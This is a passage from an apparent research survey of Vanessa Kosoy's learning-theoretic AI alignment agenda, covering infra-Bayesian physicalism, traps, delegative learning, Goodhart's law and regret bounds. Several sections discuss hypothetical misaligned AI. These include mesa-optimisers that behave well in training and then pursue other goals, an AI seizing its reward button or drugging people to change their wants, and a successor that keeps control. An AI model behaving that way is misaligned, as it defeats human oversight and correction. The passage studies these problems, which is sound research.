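The agent compares policies by restricting its belief to the cases in which its program follows each one and calculating the worst expected loss. A simple version of this rule would prevent learning, because someone could run the agent's program with false memories, and an agent that counted itself responsible for those runs could never trust its memories. Kosoy and Appel therefore hold the agent responsible for its response to a history only if the world also ran its program at every earlier stage of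 that history. They call this definition tentative.

A hypothesis under which the agent doesn't exist has no influence on its choice, because its policy makes no difference there. Hypotheses that make its existence likely gain influence, so theories of the agent's origin now affect its choice. A universe so large that it runs the agent's program on every possible input usually has little influence too, since everything happens there whatever the agent does.

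### The monotonicity restriction

The same construction forces an odd restriction on goals. Suppose an agent cares only about the experiences of being in a red room and in a green room. Let $L_R$ be its loss if the world runs only the first, $L_G$ its loss for the second, $L_{RG}$ for both and $L_\emptyset$ for neither. The theory requires

$$L_\emptyset \ge L_R \ge L_{RG}, \qquad L_\emptyset \ge L_G \ge L_{RG}$$

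Under the monotonicity principle, running more programs can never be worse. A selfish agent of this kind must therefore regard death as the worst possible outcome, and no such agent can consider a world worse than nothing. Matolcsi's example of the torture and the ice cream is based on this principle.

The restriction arises because the bridge transform can establish that a program runs but never that it doesn't. A closer look at the rock might reveal a tiny computer inside it. The hypothesis must therefore leave open whether the rock runs any given program, and the agent always assumes the worst. If the agent dislikes a program, it assumes that the program is already running and that nothing it does can change this.

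*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* lists four possible responses, which Kosoy and Appel rank roughly by plausibility. People may not be perfect physicalists, in which case the theory has to explain how dualistic agents live in a physicalist universe. The formalism may be wrong. An agent may never be certain that death is the end, so the possibility of an afterlife can lead it to rank death above the worst outcome. The last response is to accept the restriction. A year later, Kosoy still considered the restriction the strongest objection to the theory, and wrote that every solution she knew required "biting a strange philosophical bullet."

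She and Appel had also asked how badly an AI would behave if it learned a person's goals and then acted on a version that obeyed the restriction. They thought it would usually do nearly as well as the person wanted. It would choose wrongly between the destruction of everything and something even worse, but they argued that something must already have gone terribly wrong by then. As a compromise between two people, Alice and Bob, it might also create a separate world for each and ignore events in Alice's world that Bob considers atrocities.

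Marcus Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) removes the restriction by changing the transform. Its conservative bridge transform starts from the possibilities in which the physical state reveals as little as possible about the programs, then adds what is needed to make the result a consistent belief. For the rock, the 2021 transform leaves open whether the program runs, while Ogren's implies that it does not. An agent can then prefer the rock to a world that runs a program it dislikes.

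Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar change and rejected it because it could make a coarse description of the world conflict with a more detailed one. If a microscope did reveal a computer in the rock, the detailed hypothesis would contradict the coarse one instead of narrowing it down. They expected this to damage the agent's ability to learn, but did not prove it. The choice is therefore between a theory that can't express ordinary human preferences and one that may lose a property its founders thought was necessary for learning.

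### What the construction adds to learning theory

Cartesian privilege is a problem even when realizability holds. If the universe is computable, AIXI's hypothesis class contains the true hypothesis, including its bridge rules. AIXI still gives the towel hypothesis too much weight, because its prior measures simplicity in the wrong terms. Infra-Bayesian learning theory does not correct this, because its laws also describe the agent's own observations. Kosoy and Appel needed a new domain for beliefs and goals, and the bridge transform to connect beliefs to goals.

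However, the construction fails without imprecise beliefs, so the theory of non-realizable learning supplies an essential part of it. Kosoy also told Filan that most problems don't need physicalism. She thinks infra-Bayesianism, plus a computer on which the agent can run programs, is enough for an initial treatment of logical uncertainty, self-improvement and games between agents that can read each other's code. Physicalism matters for questions about the prior, such as bridge rules and anthropic reasoning, and she compared its benefit to having a better prior.

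An agent might discover physicalism by itself. AIXI can't, because a physicalist hypothesis would have to contain AIXI's own source code, which is infinitely long. But Kosoy thinks a dualistic agent with a computer might be able to run a short version of its own program and so express the hypothesis. If she is right, an agent could learn some of what the new formalism builds in.

The extension is also incomplete as a theory of learning. In 2021 Kosoy and Appel proved the basic properties of the bridge transform but no regret bounds. In the interview, Kosoy said she expected bounds showing that if a harmless experiment can reveal which universe the agent is in, the agent will do as well as if it had known from the start.

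Kosoy and Appel did prove that the new theory agrees with the old one in simple cases. They translated infra-Bayesian laws into physicalist hypotheses and showed that a selfish agent assigns every policy the same value as before, provided the environment responds only to what the agent actually does. The result fails for environments that contain predictors, where infra-Bayesianism had been most successful. If Omega predicts a selfish agent by running its program, the agent counts the simulated experience as its own. They expected that unselfish goals could avoid this problem, but left the proof for later.

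### Worlds without inputs, models with them

Michael Cohen, a researcher at Oxford, thinks the agent's boundary never needed removing. In his draft essay *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, he argues that a world-model must have inputs or outputs even though the world itself has none, because an agent evaluating an action has to supply it to some function or condition on it as one of the function's outputs. The rules that connect actions to the model are not laws of physics, but he doesn't see this as a problem. He takes the failure of Demski, Garrabrant and others to produce a full formal model without inputs and outputs as some evidence that nobody can.

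Kosoy and Appel's theory is such a formal proposal for the physical part of a hypothesis, since $\Phi$ has no channels. But it doesn't refute Cohen's main point, because their agent still compares policies by fixing the outputs of one program, which fits his description of conditioning on an output. The main disagreement is about how much complexity it adds to connect actions to a world-model. Cohen holds that it always adds some, because physics never determines how to make the connection. In Kosoy and Appel's theory, the agent knows which program it is, so no hypothesis has to describe the agent's location.

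Cohen and Kosoy disagree about the simulators for a similar reason. Cohen argues that beings who want to imitate our AI's observations must first choose our world and the place in it where those observations occur, which takes as much information as the bridge rules would, so their hypothesis saves no information. Kosoy argues that the AI's position is a random fact under the ordinary hypothesis, while the simulators' hypothesis explains it, because the simulators have a reason to choose that AI. Nobody has calculated which saving is larger, and Cohen reports that he and Christiano have struggled to get clear on the question.

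Cohen also points out that many successful world-models have inputs and outputs. Their success shows that the boundary does little harm in ordinary use. But we can't infer from it how an agent would handle rare cases like the towel and the simulators, in which a hypothesis that has fitted all the data suddenly diverges. His argument therefore justifies keeping inputs and outputs in a model, but not measuring simplicity in terms of them.

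### The boundary, the self and the goal

Kosoy regards physicalism as her best guess at how to remove the boundary between agent and world. Her hypotheses remove it from physics, but part of it remains in the agent's program, which still receives a fixed set of observations and returns a fixed set of actions. Emmy, who can alter herself, may not remain the same program. Kosoy and Appel listed uncertainty about the agent's own source code as an open problem, though they later noted that quining might remove the need to address it. Quantum physics is another difficulty, because a quantum universe has no ordinary distribution over states. A follow-up, *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, proposes a solution but still calls the framework "somewhat tentative".

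The theory gives a definite answer to the question of self-location, which Demski and Garrabrant left open. An agent is wherever its program runs, and it is meaningless to count copies that see the same thing. Kosoy defends this with the example of a computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors, since nobody can say whether it runs one copy of an AI or two. Anyone who thinks that a universe with ten copies of them is ten times as likely to be theirs as a universe with one will reject her answer. Nobody has yet proved a regret bound showing that agents who accept it learn well.

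The theory makes the most progress on stable pointers to value, meaning specifications of a goal that keep referring to the same thing as the agent's model of the world improves. Because goals concern computations, they still refer to something after a discovery about physics. But someone still has to define what the agent should value. A definition of diamond in classical chemistry and one in quantum mechanics may agree in our universe and differ in another, and Kosoy and Appel consider the choice between them a matter of definition. They also left open how to state a goal in terms of a physical theory that involves chance. For human values, they suggest the definition would come from a "theory of people" implicit in our brains, which nobody has written down.

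## Irreversible mistakes, self-reasoning and trust in successors

Physicalism changes what an agent's hypotheses describe, but an agent with the right hypotheses can still ruin itself with one action. A robot that drives off a cliff, for example, cannot use what it learns from the fall. Such traps rule out good regret bounds even when realizability holds. They also matter for two groups of problems in Demski and Garrabrant's survey, robust delegation and subsystem alignment, because an agent may be unable to undo its choice of a successor or regain control from one of its own parts.

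### Two actions and one try

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy shows the difficulty with two environments. In each, the agent chooses between actions A and B, and either choice leads to a state that it can never leave. In the first environment, A leads to the worse state and B to the better one. In the second, it is the other way round. Suppose the worse state pays 0 at every step and the better one pays 1. If the agent chooses A with probability $p$, its regret after $T$ steps is

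$$R_T = pT \ \text{ in the first environment}, \qquad R_T = (1-p)\,T \ \text{ in the second}$$

The two figures add up to $T$, so at least one is $T/2$ or more. Over a million steps, every agent loses at least half a million units of reward in one of the two environments. A class that contains both therefore has no useful regret bound, and AIXI's class contains both. Imprecise hypotheses don't help, because each environment is also a law that allows only one distribution for each policy.

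Whether a situation contains a trap depends partly on how the theorist describes it. In a 2018 discussion of her agenda, Kosoy imagined two buttons, one leading to Heaven and one to Hell. If the two ways of assigning the buttons are separate possible environments, no agent can learn which button to press. If a single environment tosses a fair coin to assign them, every policy has the same expected reward, so no policy has any regret. The agent's prospects are the same either way, but in the first description the uncertainty is ignorance, which a good learner should overcome, and in the second it is chance.

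A theorist could give up regret bounds and ask only for the policy with the highest expected reward under the prior. That policy always exists, but Kosoy reports that when there are traps, even approximating it is NP-hard, including when the prior covers a small number of deterministic environments with few states. No known algorithm solves an NP-hard problem in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size.

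Traps make planning harder. Suppose a bomb disposal robot faces a bomb with one of a hundred possible designs, and each test separates some designs from others. After ten tests the robot must cut a wire, and the wrong wire sets off the bomb. A plan is a tree that specifies the first test and then the next one for each possible result. Deciding whether some plan always identifies the design in time is NP-hard in general. If a wrong cut only reset the bomb, the robot could run its tests in almost any sensible order, because a poor order would waste only a few steps, which hardly matter in the long run. This is why fast algorithms can approach the best policy in small environments without traps. Kosoy hopes that an efficient algorithm might still guarantee some fixed share of the best expected reward when there are traps, but she does not know whether one exists.

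Other agents create many traps because they remember what an agent has done to them. Kosoy points out that either nobody can erase these memories, which makes the environment irreversible, or somebody can, which causes other problems for the usual theory.

Most theorists avoid the issue. According to *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019), some assume that there are no traps. Others divide time into episodes and judge each episode by what was still possible when it began, so later episodes don't penalize an agent for a trap it has already fallen into. Algorithms with low regret in this sense for sufficiently general classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they explore at random. That is unacceptable for an agent that controls a spacecraft or performs surgery, unless it can train in a simulation that captures everything important about the real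 task.

### Learning from an adviser

Avoiding traps requires prior knowledge, which somebody already has for any task that people can do. In delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can get this knowledge from an adviser. At each step, it either acts itself or lets the adviser act in its place, in which case it sees the adviser's action and what happens next.

The adviser must be what Kosoy calls $\epsilon$-sane, which means that it never takes an action that destroys value in the long run, and that in every state it takes some long-run optimal action with probability above $\epsilon$. It can otherwise be mediocre. For example, a gambler who pulls levers at random counts as sane if no lever does lasting harm.

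Each of the agent's hypotheses describes both the environment and the adviser. The agent uses a form of Thompson sampling, following the best policy for one randomly drawn hypothesis at a time. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser would sometimes take that action under every hypothesis it still considers. If so, the action is safe, since a sane adviser never enters a trap. If not, the agent delegates and learns from what the adviser does. It also drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold.

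This solves the problem of the two actions. In the first environment a sane adviser always chooses B, and in the second it always chooses A. Whichever action the agent prefers, one of its hypotheses implies that the adviser would never take it, so the agent delegates. The adviser then takes the right action, so the agent has no regret.

Kosoy proved a regret bound for this method. Suppose a reward $n$ steps ahead counts for $\gamma^n$ as much as an immediate one, so that the agent in effect plans about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps ahead. With $N$ hypotheses and $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions, and with $\gamma$ close enough to 1, the regret as a share of the maximum reward is less than

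$$C\,\Big(N^6 \ln N\,\big(\tfrac{1}{\epsilon}+|\mathcal{A}|\big)(\bar{t}+1)\Big)^{1/4}(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$$

where $C$ is a constant and $\bar{t}$ measures how costly a recoverable mistake can be. When the planning horizon grows from ten thousand steps to a hundred million, the last factor falls from 0.1 to 0.01. The number of times the agent needs help grows only about tenfold.

The bound gets much worse with more hypotheses. It guarantees nothing until it falls below 1. Even if every factor except those involving $N$ and $\gamma$ were 1, this would require a horizon of more than a million steps for ten hypotheses and more than $10^{36}$ steps for a million. Kosoy expected that better bounds were possible. Her theorem also requires finitely many states and actions, and a planning horizon chosen in advance. One of the hypotheses must be true of both the environment and the adviser, so the theorem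 deals with traps by assuming realizability.

Readers' objections have mostly concerned the adviser. One asked in 2018 how a person could judge which actions are safe once the AI has changed the situation, for instance by starting to build a nuclear reactor that the person doesn't understand. Kosoy suggested that the adviser keep a diary of their reasoning, which would count as part of the environment. An adviser who would never build a reactor without first reading an explanation of it would teach the AI to write an explanation before building. The reader thought this amounted to requiring the AI to be transparent, and Kosoy replied that the advantage was getting transparency from the learning method itself. A commenter on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* similarly objected that her scheme still needs people to behave well in certain ways, such as accurately judging their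 chances of success.

The adviser must also have learned about the traps somehow. Children learn from their parents, but humanity had no adviser. Kosoy's tentative explanation in 2018 was that we live in a fairly favourable environment, where it is hard for a small group to destroy everyone and large groups rarely try the same unusual thing at once. She added that this gave little comfort about AI. The same reader was not reassured either, and pointed out that most species have gone extinct.

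Another of Kosoy's approaches, which she calls expanding the safety envelope, replaces the adviser with a few actions that the agent knows to be safe from the start. By taking these actions, the agent may discover that others are safe, and taking those may reveal more. A robot that trusts only the hallway can look through a doorway, see that the kitchen floor is solid, and go in to look around. A guarantee would compare the robot with the best policy that uses only actions it could discover to be safe in this way, so leaving a treasure on the far side of an untested bridge would not count as a failure. However, an agent with a rich prior can never be quite sure that an action is safe. Kosoy considered letting it take some risks, but thought that guaranteeing any kind of optimal behaviour would then probably be intractable.

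### Running programs to learn about them

An agent that can't compute its best plan might still learn about it, since the result of a computation is a fact like any other. This is another use for the agents Kosoy calls metacognitive, which run programs and learn from the outputs. Their beliefs about what programs do are connected to their beliefs about the world.

Kosoy gave such agents the more general task of approximating the best policy when there are traps. Running a program rarely does irreversible harm, so an agent can usually learn about programs by trial and error, even if the outside world is full of traps. The bomb disposal robot can set off a million simulated bombs before it touches a real one. An agent that survives long enough can learn most facts about computations and use them to get closer to the plan it could not calculate at the start. Some of these facts may concern learning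 itself, so Kosoy argues that the agent could use them to improve its own learning algorithm, which means her answer to self-improvement also addresses logical uncertainty.

Some programs are dangerous to run because they might exploit a flaw in the hardware or simulate a hostile agent that escapes the computer. Kosoy suggests randomly varying the exact code, so that a program that depends on a precise flaw would be unlikely to work.

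Kosoy's most concrete starting point is the theory of learning finite automata, which are simple machines with a fixed number of internal states. One such machine might read a string of digits and report whether it contains an even number of 1s. Known algorithms can identify an unknown automaton with a number of queries that grows polynomially with its size. Some queries run the automaton on a chosen input, and others propose a description of it and return a counterexample if the description is wrong. An agent can make the first kind of query by running a program. In place of the second, it can use its current description to make predictions until one fails, and the number of failures before it finds the right description is also polynomial. Programs can do far more than automata, however, and Kosoy had no comparable result for richer classes. In a later review of *The Learning-Theoretic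 Agenda*, she reported several developments and called the framework increasingly important, but wrote that an in-depth analysis was still to come.

Logical induction is MIRI's main theory of the same uncertainty. It assigns prices to unproved sentences so that no efficient trader can exploit the market. Kosoy accepts that it may have a role in her framework, but criticises it on four grounds.

- It is about belief alone. Its guarantee concerns the quality of the prices, whereas she wants to guarantee how well an agent achieves its goals in the outside world.
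- Its guarantee has no useful rates. The algorithm learns from a fixed sequence of theorems that someone else chooses, which she thinks is bound to be astronomically inefficient. A metacognitive agent would choose which programs to run.
- It is not concerned with how much computation the algorithm needs.
- It does not use what it has learned to improve the way it learns.

Garrabrant and colleagues concede the points about decisions and computation, but the criticism about rates is harder to assess. The limit they proved also applies to metacognitive agents, so nobody could compute how long such an agent would take to become confident of an arbitrary theorem. Kosoy can get useful rates only by restricting the programs that the agent learns about, as automata theory does. Logical induction covers every pattern an efficient trader could exploit, but gives up those rates. It is also a finished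 theorem, while metacognitive agents are still mostly a plan. The *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list*, which Kosoy gives to her students, includes the logical induction paper as bonus material, next to her own 2017 paper on incomplete models.

### Trusting a more capable successor

A metacognitive agent that rewrites its learning algorithm has in effect built a successor. In a comment on *Robust Delegation* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018), the part of the survey that covers this subject, Garrabrant suggested that modifying oneself and building a successor feel different only because people find it much easier to change themselves than to copy themselves and change the copy.

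Demski and Garrabrant compare Vingean reflection, or trust in a successor whose actions the agent can't predict, to planning a route through an unfamiliar city. The driver chooses the roads in advance but leaves the details to a later self who will be able to see the traffic. A regret bound for this problem would have to compare the total reward the agent and its successor receive with what they would have received if the agent had chosen the best available successor. It would also have to hold for an agent that can't predict what any of the successors will do.

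Imprecise hypotheses suit this requirement well. A law can specify that a successor earns at least 0.7 per step on average without describing any of its actions. If the agent can always take back control and no successor does lasting harm, choosing among successors is like choosing among slot machines whose payouts have a guaranteed minimum. Matolcsi's result applies to that problem, so in the long run the agent earns at least the highest guaranteed average. But a more capable successor might not give back control, and choosing one would then be like choosing between A and B. There is no general regret bound for this case. Delegative reinforcement learning would handle it only if an adviser already knew which successors are safe.

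Kosoy accepted in 2018 that self-modification could be a trap. She expected an AI would at first only propose changes to itself, and a person would decide whether to accept each one after reading an explanation of why it was safe and useful. The AI would be limited to the kinds of explanation the person might have written, to keep it from being manipulative. This moves the problem to the person, who has to judge a design that may be cleverer than they are.

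Demski and Garrabrant want an account of trust that would work for arbitrarily capable successors and explain what makes trust reasonable before there is a track record. Learning from experience doesn't explain this, and neither does the infra-Bayesian update rule, which keeps a later self to its earlier plan but applies only if both selves have the same beliefs and method. Löb's theorem is an obstacle to establishing trust by reasoning. The existing results that avoid both this obstacle and endless procrastination apply only to limited agents, such as those that stop looking once they find a good enough result.

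The survey also considers the problem from the successor's side, using the example of a very capable helper trying to do what a toddler wants. The toddler's wishes may make no sense given how the world really works, and the helper could make the toddler seem to want almost anything by asking questions in the right way. Demski and Garrabrant say we don't yet know what it would mean for such a successor not to be malicious. They also want to understand corrigibility, a successor's willingness to let its maker correct it. Kosoy is pessimistic about this approach because she doesn't find corrigibility a very natural concept, though she thinks some weak versions may be feasible.

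### Regret measured by the wrong goal

A successor needs a goal, and Goodhart's law makes it dangerous to specify one by means of an imperfect measure. Let $U$ be the goal and $V$ the measure, and suppose that for every policy the two differ by at most $c$ per step. If an agent's regret according to the measure is $R^V_T$, its regret according to the goal satisfies

$$R^U_T \le R^V_T + 2cT$$

One $cT$ accounts for the measure being too low for the best policy, and the other for it being too high for the policy the agent chose. With $c = 0.02$ and 10,000 steps, the agent may lose 400 units of reward even if its measured regret is zero. The extra term grows in proportion to time, so more learning cannot remove it. If the measure is badly wrong for extreme policies, no small $c$ exists. A useful regret bound would therefore have to limit $R^U_T$ for an agent that never observes $U$.

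Kosoy had a bound of this kind by 2018, for a version of delegative learning in which the agent infers the goal from the adviser's behaviour. It assumes that at every step the adviser is more likely to take the optimal action than any other. The agent can then improve on the adviser by avoiding the adviser's occasional lapses, but it has no guarantee of finding anything better than the adviser's usual choice. Kosoy illustrated the difficulty with an offer to play the chess champion Garry Kasparov for $100. She would refuse because she would expect to lose, but an AI that could beat him would not be able to tell from her refusal whether she disliked chess, disliked money or expected to lose. The other results in her agenda don't solve this problem. The regret bound in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* assumes the reward function is known, and for agents that care about things they don't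 observe, she notes that ruling out traps isn't enough to make learning possible.

Kosoy proposes that an AI is aligned if it approximately maximises the user's utility function, averaged according to the user's beliefs. She has sketched a design meant to meet this standard, called Physicalist Superimitation. For each hypothesis about the universe, the AI would use the physicalist test to find which programs the universe runs, and her measure of agency to find which of those programs are agents. It would identify the user as the agent it interacts with most closely in its earliest moments, infer the user's goal from the user's program, and pursue that goal with greater ability than the user has. Kosoy describes the proposal as informal, and it has no regret bound.

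Demski and Garrabrant argue that the usual statistical remedy, Bayesian correction, also requires knowledge that the learner lacks. Suppose the true quality of a proposal is typically within one point of zero, and the measure adds or subtracts 10 points with equal odds. A Bayesian who sees a score of 10.3 concludes that the true quality is almost certainly 0.3, because the alternative, 20.3, would be extremely improbable. This correction works only because the learner knows how the noise arises. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that any prior can account for the flaws of proposals heavily optimised to look good according to that prior.

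Demski and Garrabrant are also concerned about agents that tamper with the source of the measure. If people reward an AI by pressing a button, an AI that seizes the button has no regret as measured by the observed reward. One remedy is for the AI to evaluate its plans by its current estimate of what people want, which makes seizing the button look bad. But if the AI learns that estimate from people, it may have a reason to change them instead, for example with a drug that makes them want only the drug. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that we need a way of referring to human values that doesn't encourage an agent to tamper with whatever holds them.

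David Manheim, who wrote a paper with Garrabrant on the kinds of Goodhart's law, found the case where an adversary manipulates the measure less distinctive. In a comment on *Robust Delegation*, he suggested that the measure fails in the same ways whether or not other agents are involved. He thought other agents add conflict over resources and coordination problems, which are closer to the rest of embedded agency, such as the need for small models of complex systems.

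### Optimisers inside the agent

An agent may be tampered with by one of its own parts. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent with one part that forms accurate beliefs and another that uses these beliefs to judge its own success. If the second part becomes much more capable, it may find it easier to deceive the first than to succeed. They call a design that avoids this danger robust to relative scale. A part working on a subgoal poses a similar problem. A house-building agent needs a part that designs stairs, and that part should care about stairs only as parts of houses. But if it had to understand the whole goal, it would be a second house-building agent.

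Search is harder to control, because nobody chooses the goals of what it finds. It may produce a mesa-optimiser, an optimiser that learns to perform well during training only so that the search keeps it, then pursues a different goal. One precaution is to simulate the end of training many times and check whether the system's behaviour changes. Demski and Garrabrant expect this to work poorly, because machine learning usually aims for good performance on average. A hostile optimiser can perform well on average and still make one error when it will do the most damage.

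Kosoy regards this as a case of learning from a bad prior. In learning theory, a model a search might find is a hypothesis in the learner's class. If the learner's initial beliefs differ too much from the user's, it may converge on a hypothesis the user would have rejected, including one that contains a hostile agent. Where there are no traps, a regret bound for the whole class limits the total damage, because a hostile hypothesis can mislead the learner only until its predictions fail. Where there are traps, the bound would have to hold even though the learner could lose all future reward through a single bad step.

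Delegative reinforcement learning gives such a bound for a short list of hypotheses. Kosoy applied it to the problem of beings who simulate an AI's observations to make it expect a disaster. While the AI is unsure whether it lives in their simulation, it delegates when the difference matters. The adviser acts like someone on Earth, so the AI can discard the simulators' hypothesis. Kosoy acknowledged that this fails if the simulators' hypothesis is initially overwhelmingly more probable than the true one. If it were $2^{100}$ times more probable, the algorithm would drop the true hypothesis before making any observations. To handle this case, she relies on physicalism to improve the prior. She conjectures that two physicalist agents with similar priors and mostly shared evidence will reach similar conclusions, so simulators could not easily fool an AI without also fooling its user.

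No bound of this kind exists for the large classes that modern machine learning searches. In the discussion of *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, Kosoy claimed that any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm, including one based on deep neural networks, must have regret that vanishes on average over some natural prior, although nobody yet knows how to describe the prior. Even if she is right, vanishing average regret would not rule out a catastrophic error in a case to which the prior gives little weight.

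Demski and Garrabrant's objection, which goes beyond the choice of bound, is that theorists only understand how to optimise by searching through many candidates that they don't understand and keeping one that works. Restricting the search to fast programs doesn't solve the problem, because a slightly longer program can start misbehaving much later. They want a theory of how an agent can solve a problem by working it out, though they also ask how anyone could solve an unfamiliar problem without trying things.

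### Theorems without traps and agents that exist

Most regret bounds assume that there are no traps. A 2025 thread on Demski's shortform discussed whether infra-Bayesianism could lead to safer AI that companies would choose over agents built on large language models. One commenter doubted that results for environments without traps were relevant to building such an AI. A competitive version of infra-Bayesianism would probably be a change to the training of language-model agents that made them generalise more cautiously. It would keep the theory's pessimism about uncertainty but lose most of its theorems.

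Kosoy replied that she doesn't regard building a safer language-model agent as a viable route to aligned AI, and she did not defend the theorems as a guide to today's systems. Her best guess at a viable route is Physicalist Superimitation. She thinks researchers need a theory of agents before they can be confident about which approach is promising. She declined to discuss practical shortcuts in public because she considered the information dangerous to spread.

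Kosoy's reply concedes much of the objection, since it makes the value of the theorems depend on a theory that doesn't exist yet. The commenter doubted that anyone could complete a theory of agents soon. Kosoy answered that she meant "complete" in the sense that information theory is complete, since engineers can use it to design communication systems although research on it continues. She thought it unlikely that any method would achieve much within two years, but more likely than not that more than fifteen years remained. The commenter agreed with all of this.

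## What has been proved, 2023 to 2026: regret bounds and their computational cost

Kosoy's programme depends on provable guarantees, and in 2023 it had few. In *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, David Matolcsi judged the general guarantees "pretty weak", though he thought the theory might be a step towards better ones. The broadest result he reported covers laws with finitely many hidden states, under which the agent can always get from any state to any other whatever Murphy does. An agent can learn any class of such laws, so its regret per step shrinks to zero. But Matolcsi's examples show that an agent can have low regret under every law in its class and still behave very badly.

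### Foolish habits that cause no regret

In a version of his first example with simple numbers, an agent watches a sequence of 0s and 1s that its actions do not affect. It incurs a loss of 1 for each 1 in the sequence. At every step it also chooses between an action that adds no loss and a pointless one that adds 0.3. Its class contains only laws that keep the probability of a 1 within some fixed range, such as 0.2 to 0.7, at every step. Its policy is to take the pointless action until the sequence first fails to alternate between 0 and 1, and never again after that.

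This policy has low regret under every law in the class. If the range is 0.2 to 0.7, Murphy can produce a 0 followed by a 1 with probability at most 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, so ten such pairs in a row have a probability of about 0.3 percent. The agent therefore almost never repeats the pointless action long enough to matter. If the law allows any probability from 0 to 1, Murphy could keep the pattern going forever, but the agent would lose only 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 per step. Murphy prefers an unbroken run of 1s, which makes the agent lose 1 per step. Yet if the real sequence does alternate, the agent takes the pointless action forever.

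Richer laws rule out this habit but leave room for others. Matolcsi's next sequence has a 1 at every position whose number is square-free, meaning that no square larger than 1 divides it, and a 0 elsewhere. No law with finitely many states describes this sequence exactly, but one such law requires a 0 at every position divisible by 4 or 9. Under this law, Murphy can put a 1 in at most two thirds of the positions, so an agent that always takes the free action loses at most 0.667 per step. About 60.8 percent of all numbers are square-free. If the agent took the pointless action whenever it saw the square-free pattern, Murphy could produce that pattern and make the agent lose 0.908 per step, a regret of about 0.24 per step. An agent that has learned the law therefore cannot have this habit.

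A partial law can therefore protect an agent in an environment that none of its laws describes fully, which an ordinary hypothesis with finitely many states cannot do here. The protection depends on how closely the law fits. If the pointless action added a loss of only 0.05, the agent would lose 0.658 per step on the square-free pattern. That is less than the 0.667 that Murphy can inflict, so the agent could keep the habit. A law that also requires a 0 at every 25th position lowers Murphy's limit to 0.64, and the agent then drops the habit. Matolcsi concluded that the agent needs a class that approximates every environment it is likely to meet but is still small enough for the agent to use. He was sceptical that theorists could say much about which classes meet both conditions.

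### Agnostic bounds and simplicity priors

Imprecise hypotheses are not the only way to seek guarantees without realizability. Agnostic reinforcement learning keeps ordinary hypotheses and accepts a penalty for their falsehood. If $d(\mu,\mathcal{M})$ is the distance from the true environment $\mu$ to the nearest hypothesis in the class, the aim is a bound of the form

$$R_T(\mu) \le f(T) + c\,d(\mu,\mathcal{M})\,T$$

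where $f(T)$ grows more slowly than $T$ and $c$ is a constant. Suppose $f(T)=\sqrt{T}$ and $c\,d(\mu,\mathcal{M})=0.01$. Over a million steps, the first term allows a loss of 1,000 and the second a loss of 10,000. Over 100 million steps, the figures are 10,000 and a million. More data cannot reduce the second loss per step, so a small error in the model matters more the longer the agent lives.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* cites a bound of this kind by Zanette and colleagues, for a learner that models only the value of each action, not how the environment works. Kosoy sees a drawback in the agnostic approach, because an agent that follows the best policy for its prior may not satisfy such a bound. Her translation of ordinary environments into imprecise laws removes this drawback, since the best policy for a prior over a learnable class of laws has low regret. In bandit problems, the usual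 agnostic guarantee is also possible, with regret measured against the best policy in a fixed set. According to Kosoy and Pathak, regret then grows with the square root of the number of policies, which is a thousand for a million policies.

The other approach relies on a prior that favours simple hypotheses. In 2011, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane studied a universal predictor on sequences in which every even bit is 1 and an arbitrary, possibly uncomputable process chooses the odd bits, so there may be no computable hypothesis that describes the whole sequence. They proved that the predictor's probability of a 1 on even bits still converges to 1, provided that its mixture is normalized in the standard way to give a proper probability distribution. They left open the case in which the even bits are random, for example 1 with probability two thirds. Kusum's later bound covers that case, but only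 for a predictor with a reflective oracle.

Good predictions again do not ensure good actions. Matolcsi imagines an agent whose observations spell out a promise in Morse code: if it keeps taking an action that loses it reward until a certain step, a long run of rewards will follow. The rewards never come, and the next message contains an apology and a new promise. If the prior favours hypotheses in which such promises are kept, and all the other hypotheses make Morse code extremely unlikely, each new message convinces the agent again, and it can waste a substantial share of its life. A simplicity prior may help, because a world in which the promises are kept is not obviously simpler than one that rewards the opposite behaviour. But Matolcsi did not know whether an agent with a universal prior would learn to avoid the action. An infra-Bayesian agent with a similarly contrived prior over laws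 can be misled by the same messages.

### A game against a constrained adversary

Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, her master's thesis at the Hebrew University, proved a bound with a definite rate for the simplest kind of repeated decision, the choice between slot machines. She and Appel later renamed the problem robust bandits. The learner knows a set $X$ of arms, a set $D$ of outcomes, a reward function $r(x,y)$ and a class $H$ of hypotheses, each of which gives a credal set of outcome distributions for every arm. An adversary, who takes Murphy's part, secretly picks one hypothesis $h^*$. In each of $T$ rounds, the learner picks an arm $x_t$, the adversary picks any distribution in $h^*(x_t)$, and the learner sees an outcome $y_t$ drawn from it. The best reward that any arm guarantees under hypothesis $h$ is

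$$V_h = \max_{x}\ \min_{Q \in h(x)}\ \mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[r(x,\cdot)\big]$$

and the regret is

$$R_T = T\,V_{h^*} - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(x_t,y_t)\Big]$$

The benchmark is what a player who knew $h^*$ but not the adversary's choices could guarantee. The best policy in hindsight would be a more ambitious benchmark, but it is unworkable in general. Appel and Kosoy cite a family of problems, due to Tian and colleagues, in which regret measured that way grows exponentially with episode length.

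For example, suppose the learner sets two dials, whose positions $(x_1,x_2)$ form a point in a disc of radius 1. It then sees two readings, $u$ and its reward $s$, which also form a point in a disc of radius 1. Under the true hypothesis, the average of $u$ is $0.6\,x_1$, and $s$ is constrained only by the disc. The adversary will make the average of $s$ as low as the disc allows, which is $-\sqrt{1-(0.6\,x_1)^2}$. With the dials at $(0,1)$, the average of $u$ is 0 and the guaranteed average reward is −1. At $(1,0)$, the average of $u$ is 0.6 and the guaranteed average reward is −0.8, which is the best possible. The learner doesn't know that only the first dial matters or that the factor is 0.6, but it can find out by watching $u$, without ever having to predict $s$.

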